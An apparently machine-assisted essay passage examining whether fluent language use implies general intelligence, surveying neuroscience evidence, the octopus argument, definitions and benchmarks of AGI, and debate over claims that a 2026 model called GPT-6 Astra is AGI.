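Mahowald and colleagues consider it a fallacy to assume that a fluent speaker is a capable thinker. People readily make this assumption because the two abilities come together in everyday life. Mahowald and colleagues also warn against concluding that a model is bad at language because it reasons badly.

Their evidence comes from the human brain. When volunteers read or hear sentences in a scanner, a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, becomes active. This network does not respond when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about other people's beliefs. Logic, mathematics and code activate a separate set of areas, the multiple demand network.

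In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) say that the brain's language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. They propose that these areas extract only a shallow meaning, and that deeper understanding requires passing information to the parts of the brain that deal with minds, objects and places. They acknowledge that there is strong evidence of this for only a few brain systems, most clearly the one for thinking about other minds.

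According to Mahowald and colleagues, some people who have lost nearly all their language to brain damage, a condition called aphasia, can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes three men with severe damage to their grammar who could still calculate. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) notes that such patients could even do nested arithmetic.

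These cases show that people can think without language, but the argument from AI-completeness is about whether a system can use language well without thinking. Semantic dementia is more relevant to that question. People with this disease can still speak fluently after losing knowledge such as the usual color of a pumpkin, though the loss limits what they can usefully say.

Some researchers dispute how separate language and thought are. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) cites a 2015 study by Baldo and colleagues that reported impaired reasoning in people with aphasia or delayed language. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites newer work with aphasia patients that suggests logical reasoning does not depend on language. Language may also help thinking develop, even if adults can then think without it. Mahowald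 and colleagues note that children who gain access to language late develop social reasoning late.

The distinction between formal and functional competence makes fluent writing weaker evidence of general intelligence. It also supports the first step of the argument from AI-completeness, because functional competence includes reasoning and knowledge by definition. A machine with full functional competence would need something that performs the functions of the brain's networks outside the language network.

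### Whether the distinction holds for models trained to reason

Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. They noted that GPT-3 struggled to add three-digit numbers and GPT-4 struggled with arithmetic on large numbers, but those examples are now old, and the gap has closed in formal reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann point to gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has since proved results that had defeated professional mathematicians.

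This progress partly supports Mahowald and colleagues. They doubted that next-word prediction alone would produce functional competence, and much of the improvement came from further training on problems with checkable answers. But the researchers also expected that future systems would probably need to combine a language model with other models for reasoning. In fact, a single network can learn a great deal of both language and reasoning.

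Models still acquire the two kinds of competence at different times. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked OLMo 2, whose training records are public. The model exceeded 80% on grammar tests within 25 billion tokens of training, but took at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false-belief tasks, in which it had to predict where a character would look for an object that another character had moved in their absence. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that well-formed prose appeared between 5 and 13 billion tokens, while scores on mathematics and common sense followed a different course.

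Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for separate formal and functional mechanisms inside five models. For each of ten tasks, they found the circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task by itself. Circuits for formal and functional tasks overlapped little, but so did circuits for different formal tasks, so they found no single language network like the brain's. Still, a circuit for one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones.

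In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a clearer division with 46 tasks and six larger models. They used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, to estimate which neurons mattered most for each task. They then replaced the activity of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with their activity on the alternative problem, and measured how much accuracy fell on other tasks.

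| Neurons disrupted | Fall on other tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Less than 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Disrupting the language neurons produced grammatical errors but left reasoning mostly intact, while disrupting the physical reasoning neurons produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. This is good evidence that grammar and reasoning rely on largely different neurons, at least on short test problems. The six models were trained to follow instructions but were not reasoning models, so the experiment cannot show whether reasoning training changes how separate these neurons are.

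All six models did well on all four kinds of task, so separate neurons do not make a model bad at reasoning. The distinction between language and thought still describes how models work, but it no longer implies that a model good at language will reason poorly.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define form as the visible or audible signs, such as letters and sounds, and meaning as the connection between those signs and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve.

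They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns and learns which replies usually follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions, and asks how B's attempt went and how to improve the design. The octopus does not know what the words refer to, so it can only send the kind of praise that B used to send. Later a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Nothing in the old messages helps, so the octopus has no useful advice.

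The story's prediction about behavior has held up poorly, since today's models can give sensible advice about catapults and bears. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while today's models also train on engineering manuals and wilderness guides, and many train on images. But models trained on text alone can answer such questions too, so text supports far more useful behavior than the story suggests.

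Bender and Koller also use the story to make a claim about meaning that no conversation could refute. Even if the octopus saved A's life, they could say that its words were not connected to sticks or bears. Keller and Eisenmann distinguish accounts on which a machine understands if it performs well enough from accounts on which it also needs suitable internal representations of the world. Performance matters most for the argument from AI-completeness, since a system that could advise people on any problem would have very broad abilities whether or not its words had meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

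### Whether predicting text requires a model of the world

In a well-known 2023 reply, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a long detective novel that ends with the detective announcing the culprit's name. To predict that name, he argued, a model has to work out who committed the crime. Han and colleagues use a similar example and say the prediction might involve deduction to rule out suspects, social reasoning about motives, and physical reasoning about whether a bullet could have come through a window.

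The example extends Manning's point that facts about the world help a model predict the next word. The argument is that, with enough training, a model should come to represent whatever the text is about.

The weak point is that training rewards any one inference very little. Suppose a novel has five suspects, and a model without any insight gives the culprit's name a probability of 0.20. The error on that token is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. If the model solves the case and raises the probability to 0.90, the error falls to 0.11. If the novel is 100,000 tokens long, that lowers the average error by only 0.000015. The model could also do fairly well by remembering reviews that reveal the ending or by choosing the least likely suspect. Training rewards reasoning much more when the same kind of inference helps across millions of texts.

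Keller and Eisenmann argue that next-word prediction is not too simple a goal to produce something like thought. They point out that evolution favors survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The comparison shows that a simple goal can lead to complex abilities, but only experiments can show which abilities a particular model has.

One method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 experiment by Bürger and colleagues, who recorded the activity of Llama-3-8B, a small model, as it processed true and false statements. Their probe identified new statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. The model's internal activity therefore carried information about truth, though a probe alone cannot show that the model uses it.

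To test that, researchers can change the activity and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas, followed by Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with California activity, the model answered Sacramento. So the model used the intermediate step and hadn't just memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Keller and Eisenmann caution that this kind of tracing works for only some prompts.

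Smaller experiments show both success and failure. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi trips in New York. The model almost always gave valid directions, but the map they reconstructed from its output had impossible streets, and the model became much less reliable when trips included detours.

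Predicting sequences can therefore lead a model to learn more than surface patterns and represent what the sequences are about, as the Othello result shows. But the taxi result shows that this representation can be inaccurate or incomplete even when the model's predictions are excellent.

### LeCun and Browning on the limits of language

The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a different objection in their 2022 essay *AI and the Limits of Language*. They argued that language conveys only a small part of what people know. Much of the rest comes from seeing, touching and acting, and people rarely write it down because everyone already knows it. On this view, a system that learns from language alone will never come close to human intelligence, however much text it is trained on. *Large Language Models* (2023) groups the essay with Bender and Koller's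 paper because both contrast mastery of language with something beyond it.

LeCun later quantified the argument. A large language model might train on 10¹³ tokens of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the eyes send the brain about 20 million bytes per second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about 50 times as much data as the model gets.

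The comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of what we see barely changes from one second to the next. People who are blind from birth also receive almost none of this data, yet they can become as intelligent as anyone else. This suggests that vision is less important than the comparison implies, but it doesn't show that text alone is enough, since blind people still learn from touch, sound and movement.

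Evidence from animals offers some support for Browning and LeCun. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes pigeons that learned from photographs to pick out pictures with a person in them, including pictures they had not seen before. The pigeons learned a useful category from vision alone, but this does not rule out a system learning the same category from text.

Some errors by language models do fit the argument. In one test of social reasoning, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that the character would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. According to Keller and Eisenmann, later work found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated what a physical detail implied, such as that someone can see through a transparent bag. The models could reason about beliefs but lacked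 a fact about the world that people seldom mention.

Developers have since trained many models on images, sound and video, and language models can also help control robots. The argument about text-only systems does not apply directly to these models. They partly support Browning and LeCun, since developers found other kinds of data worth adding. They also show that a system can start with language without being limited to it.

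It is less clear how much models gain from images. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews a study that gave AI systems quizzes about neurological cases. Claude 3.5 scored 76.8% both with and without the brain scans, and beat two of the three medical experts. Evidently, either the written case descriptions contained much of what it needed or it made poor use of the scans. Either way, accepting images as input does not by itself give a model the kind of knowledge that people get from seeing.

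### Recent disagreement about whether models use language competently

Researchers still disagree about whether language models use language competently, partly because they judge the models by different standards. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked whether models interpret sentences as people do. They gave 25 models and 313 people short scenarios in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish.

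In one scenario, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. The expected answer to whether Paul got the money is no. People gave the expected answer about 88% of the time across items of this kind. Strict logic leaves the question open, because Mary did not say what happens if Paul doesn't mow the lawn. In another scenario, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, and John is not hungry. The expected answer is that the pizza is there anyway.

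Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed strict logic. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if", which gives the expected answer about the lawn but not about the pizza. Models trained to reason did no better than the rest.

This is evidence that the models' default interpretations differ from people's. It is weaker evidence that the models are incompetent, because the scoring counted a logically correct answer about the lawn as an error. People gave the expected answer to questions like the pizza one only 57% of the time. The researchers also sorted people's answers into true, false and "undetermined", but sorted the models' answers only into true and false. A fairer test of ability would tell the models to answer as they would in an ordinary conversation.

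Instructions can make a large difference to how well models score. Lappin describes a 2022 study in which older models scored below chance on verb agreement in certain nested sentences, and people did better. A later researcher noticed that the people had received instructions and the models had not. With two examples in the prompt, even a fairly small model did at least as well as people.

Lappin concludes that models equal or surpass people on many language tasks but process language differently and reason less flexibly. Much of the evidence about reasoning comes from older models such as BERT (2018) and GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about current systems. In a newer comparison, people and five models wrote stories about sequences of film images. The people's stories scored 0.50 on a combined measure of coherence, and the best models' scored 0.45. With a more detailed prompt, the scores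 were closer, at 0.48 and 0.46.

The human stories were also harder for language models to predict, which Lappin takes as a possible sign of originality. But unpredictability is a poor measure of originality, since random words are even less predictable. The coherence scores are better evidence of a human lead, but the lead is small and the scores cover only one kind of writing.

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, thinks a system should be judged by whether it can do things with words. Some critics fault ChatGPT because it cannot correctly diagram a sentence's grammar. Lupyan replies that a five-year-old cannot do so either, yet uses language very well. He also cites the Turing test results and ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, and doubts that so many people could have mistaken parroting for competence.

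Lupyan's standard suits the question of AI-completeness better than requiring models to process language as people do, because the argument is about what a system can do. But his evidence is narrower than his conclusion. The Turing test he cites lasted only five minutes, and heavy use of online translation doesn't show that it matches a professional's, since people also used it heavily when it was far worse. The evidence supports competence in everyday writing and conversation, well short of the unrestricted use of language that the argument requires.

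## What makes an intelligence general

A system that uses language well on many subjects can count as general by one definition but not by another. Definitions differ on which tasks matter, which people to compare the system with, and whether to judge it by what it can already do or by how efficiently it learns.

In a 1997 paper, Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that could do almost any work that needs human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues recount that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same term independently in 2001, for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The book's description of AGI included learning to solve problems that a system had no information about when it was created. Later definitions still differ in whether they stress work, as in Gubrud's paper, or learning, as in Goertzel's book.

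### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most mathematical account in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed dozens of definitions by psychologists and others, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a reward. In one example, two coins are tossed each round, and the player wins a dollar for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins were biased, an intelligent player would eventually notice and change the guess.

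The formula adds up the agent's success in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

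There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves the weight for each extra bit of complexity. Suppose a guessing game takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 100. The guessing game has a weight of about 0.001, and chess about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A perfect chess player that can do nothing else therefore scores close to zero. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a crude program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. They also point out that Kasparov would still play well if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

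No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the definition's major downside and proposes a practical estimate.

The ranking also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so even a fixed number of bits can change the weights enormously. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a suitable choice of language can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment. In a language with a very short command for chess, for example, Deep Blue could look highly intelligent.

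### Efficiency at learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system any level of skill at a given task with enough practice or built-in knowledge.

A fair measure must therefore account for what a system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the practice. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and spend ten hours on an unfamiliar game. The one that plays better is more intelligent by this definition, even if a third system plays better still after a million hours.

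Chollet argues that a measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks, so he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to cover every possible environment. He thinks the only range we can meaningfully assess is the tasks that matter to people. He therefore proposes tests that require no language or school knowledge and assume only what people seem to know from birth, such as that objects persist when out of sight.

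On this account, the intelligent system is the training program, and the finished game-playing network is just its product. Language models make it harder to say what to measure, since a trained model can also learn a new task from instructions and examples in its input. A language model learns very inefficiently during training, needing trillions of words where a child needs millions, but once trained it may learn a new task from a handful of examples. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, applies the stricter standard of efficiency over the whole training. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Bach's view that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less.

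### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition ties the term to something that matters to nearly everyone, and it does not require a theory of intelligence.

The charter's definition leaves open whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and whether physical work counts. It also doesn't require any one system to be general. Machines already do most of the work that occupied people in 1800, such as spinning and threshing, but each machine does only one job.

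Profit is an even weaker guide to whether an AI is general. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. OpenAI now gives the term AGI less prominence. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 focus more on the present than its charter did.

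### Levels of breadth and depth

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. They proposed five levels of performance:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
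| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system can be narrow or general at any level. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces examples from Morris and colleagues, including AlphaGo as a narrow Virtuoso and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrowly Superhuman. A general system has to meet the level's standard on most cognitive tasks. Physical abilities make it more general but are not required. Morris and colleagues placed the language models of the time at the first general level, Emerging AGI.

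"Competent AGI", the second level, is closest to what most people mean by AGI, but it is a high standard. If "skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, a Competent AGI must match the typical accountant at accounting, the typical chemist at chemistry, and so on across most fields. Hardly anyone could do that, so a system could be far more versatile than any one person and still fall short.

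In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize the division of AI systems into narrow and general, and propose five levels of generality instead. This seems right, since a system that can do half of all office tasks fits neither label well.

Some people now use "AGI" for something much stronger. One definition collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, distinguishes AGI from artificial superintelligence (ASI). It places AGI at Morris's Competent level, while ASI would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

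### The cognitive profile of an educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They based their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. It gave them ten domains, worth ten points each:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
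|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a story from the day before | 0 | 0 |
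| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and state facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gets full marks in reading and writing and none in storing new memories. The reading and writing tasks are fairly basic, so full marks do not mean mastery of language in every sense. But the result shows that a model can do everything an ordinary literacy test requires and still have large gaps elsewhere.

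Some smaller gaps are not visible in the totals. GPT-5 scored zero for both visual reasoning and avoiding invented facts. Its four points for retrieval all came from producing ideas and words fluently.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses. A model that keeps nothing from one session to the next can seem to remember a project if the software puts all the old documents back into its input. They consider this inefficient and doubt that it would work for tasks that take weeks.

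Hendrycks and colleagues' numerical standard is stricter than their definition in words. AGI requires a score of 100%, which they describe as mastery of every dimension tested, and many well-educated adults would lose points on calculus or musical rhythm. Grading also depends partly on judgment, because they specify tasks for people to assess by hand rather than providing an automatic test. As of August 2026, their website gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there are no official scores for 2026 models.

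### How an average can hide a zero

The total score in this test is the arithmetic mean of the domain scores, so a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a score could mislead, because a system with a zero in memory storage, for example, would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

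Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the scores, the generalized mean:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores in the n domains, and p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. When p is −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest score. This is what happens to a system with 100% in nine domains:

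| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Fourati's coherence measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, one point above the published total.)

Fourati's intermediate result for GPT-5, a geometric mean of 16%, is misleading because the geometric mean of any profile with a zero is exactly 0. The calculation gets 16% by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. The formula takes the tenth root of the product of ten domain scores, so even a score of one millionth multiplies the result by only about 0.25. The coherence measure depends less on how zeros are handled and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

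Fourati also argues that 24% fits GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. The better argument is that some abilities depend on others. Someone who cannot retain anything new cannot learn a job, however good they are at mathematics. But it doesn't follow that every domain is essential. A deaf person may score zero on auditory processing and be as generally intelligent as anyone else, yet the geometric mean would give that person an overall score of zero.

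The weights are another problem. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights treat slowness as no worse than an inability to retain anything, and suggests giving more weight to abilities that are more central to human intelligence. His illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed, with memory storage at 7%. Applied to the published results, they raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%, because they give less weight to memory storage, its worst domain. Weights based largely on how people's test scores vary are a poor guide here, since nearly everyone who takes such tests can form new memories.

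Reynolds's other objection, that a single test cannot show whether an ability lasts, is more persuasive. He recommends testing again after a delay, without the original material in the model's input.

An average score can also hide which tasks within a domain a system fails. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out that two systems can have the same mean even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones. They propose measuring how success changes as tasks get harder. A system that succeeds up to some level of difficulty and then fails is more predictable, and in their terms more general, than one whose successes are scattered across levels of difficulty.

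Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a sample of adults in ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows), without combining the results into a single total. A system above the median in all ten would do at least as well as half of the sample in each faculty. A system weak in any one would probably be unable to do some tasks that most people can do.

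### The claim that current models are already general

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, answer that it does. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who co-wrote the Turing test study.)

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. They define it as enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means covering several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means more than superficial performance in them. Ordinary people, as clear cases of general intelligence, set the standard for how much is enough. Nobody masters every field, so AI should not have to either. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without access to their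 inner experience, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge AI in the same way. They accuse some skeptics of moving the standard each time a model meets it.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) replies that this reasoning is circular. Developers train language models to produce text that looks intelligent, so such text is poor evidence of intelligence. Salvaggio argues that when a model passes the bar exam, we should infer only that it behaves as if it knows the law.

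The objection works well against tests that depend on impressing a judge, such as a five-minute chat, but is much weaker for tasks with checkable results. Salvaggio concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. A mathematical proof is likewise correct or not regardless of how its author thinks.

Critics have also objected that people and models are not comparable black boxes, since engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting text. But we can know a network's training goal without knowing what it has learned, and a claim about the range of a system's abilities does not depend on how the system produces them. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) finds fault with details of the argument and concludes that the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

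Chen et al. and Hendrycks et al. reach different conclusions mainly because they count different abilities. Chen et al.'s five domains do not include forming new memories. Ordinary people can all form new memories, which seems to favor including that ability. On the other hand, Henry Molaison, an American who lost nearly all ability to form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests. Few people would say he had lost general intelligence, but he could not live independently or hold an ordinary job. An AI system with the same deficit could therefore be generally intelligent in Chen et al.'s sense and still be unable to replace most workers.

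### Whether human intelligence is general

Chen and colleagues set aside the possibility that even people lack general intelligence, a view LeCun defends. In December 2025 he said that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is highly specialized. He thinks people seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to grasp. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis wrote that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

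LeCun replied with a calculation. If the optic nerve carries a million signals, each on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images. A yes-or-no visual task assigns an answer to each image, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. Describing all the connections in a brain takes perhaps 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, so brains can differ in at most 2^(3 × 10¹⁵) ways, a vanishingly small fraction of the number of possible tasks.

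The calculation is correct, but it proves only that people are not universal, which Hassabis had already granted. Almost all of those tasks assign answers at random, with no pattern to learn and no use to anyone, and any computer that could physically exist would fail them too.

LeCun conceded that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objects to using "general" to mean "human-level". *On the Measure of Intelligence* had already combined the two positions, arguing that human thinking is specialized but that people can learn to do things far beyond the circumstances in which they evolved. LeCun has a good case by Legg and Hutter's measure. They suspected that people might not score much higher on it than some learning programs, because much of the brain is devoted to processing information from the human senses. But people can do a very wide range of the tasks they care about,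 and AGI usually refers to that range.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Both run companies that profit from excitement about AI, and neither specified a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, responded to Huang with a standard that he and Miles Brundage had already proposed. They had listed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

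Astra clearly qualifies under the most permissive accounts. Chen and colleagues made their case before Astra existed, about less capable models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google goes further. Musser reports that he thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general even though they were barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas also considers language "AGI-complete", because he sees no clean separation between a model's linguistic and reasoning abilities. Han and colleagues' experiments count against that reason, since disrupting a model's language neurons left its reasoning mostly intact. But his claim that early models could attempt an open-ended range of tasks doesn't depend on language and reasoning being inseparable.

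Astra is not AGI under OpenAI's charter if physical work counts, because it cannot do most of what builders, nurses and cooks do. If only computer work counts, the answer is less clear. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of AI agents. These scores don't suggest that Astra outperforms people at most jobs, but neither test compares it with workers across the economy.

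Genewein and colleagues judge that current models are superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" for Competent AGI. Their judgment is an informed opinion, because their paper cites AI results from after Astra's release but does not measure Astra or any other model on most cognitive tasks.

On Chollet's account, the best evidence is Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between steps. The organization that runs the test says that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The score also does not show how much Astra's earlier training helped, which Chollet's definition requires evaluators to take into account.

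Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model produced the proof and that Astra helped to formalize and check it. The proof therefore adds less to the case for Astra than its timing suggests, because generality is a property of one system, and the combined achievements of several systems do not make any one of them general.

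Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found a similar split for earlier models. He tested the claim that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based purely on task performance supported the claim. He did all the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Account of generality | Does GPT-6 Astra qualify? | Reason |
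|---|---|---|
| Success in every computable environment | Cannot be applied | No one can calculate the score, and it has no threshold for AGI |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Undecided | Strong result on one test, with unknown help from earlier training |
| Most economically valuable work | No if physical work counts, otherwise untested | No comparison with workers across the economy |
| Competent AGI | Probably not | Judgment of Google DeepMind researchers, without a full test |
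| Full marks in ten cognitive domains | Cannot be applied yet | No official score for Astra |
| Above the human median in ten faculties | Cannot be applied yet | Good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition |
| Enough breadth and depth, by comparison with ordinary people | Yes | Earlier models already qualified, according to Chen and colleagues |
| Able to attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Yes | The first large language models already qualified, according to Agüera y Arcas |

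## Whether ability in one domain carries over to others

A model with a wide range of abilities may have learned each one separately, or learning some of them may have helped it with the rest. Most definitions of generality leave out this difference, but it affects how well a model will do on tasks its developers never considered.

Transfer means that training a model on one task makes it better at others. This is easy to confuse with a different pattern, in which models good at one task tend to be good at others.

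Abilities in two domains can be correlated even if improving one does not improve the other. Among children aged five to fifteen, those who know more words also tend to run faster, because older children do better at both. Teaching a child new words will not make the child run faster. In the same way, a new language model may beat an old one at both chemistry and poetry even if neither ability helped the other.

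### How factor analysis works

Psychologists noticed more than a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that describe such patterns by reducing many test scores to a few underlying dimensions. If one dimension accounts for much of the variation, researchers call it a general factor.

The simplest version, principal component analysis, first puts every test on the same scale, so that each has a variance of 1. It then looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from one model to another. This sum is the first component. If there are n tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the best weights are equal, and the first component accounts for this share of the total variance:

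(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

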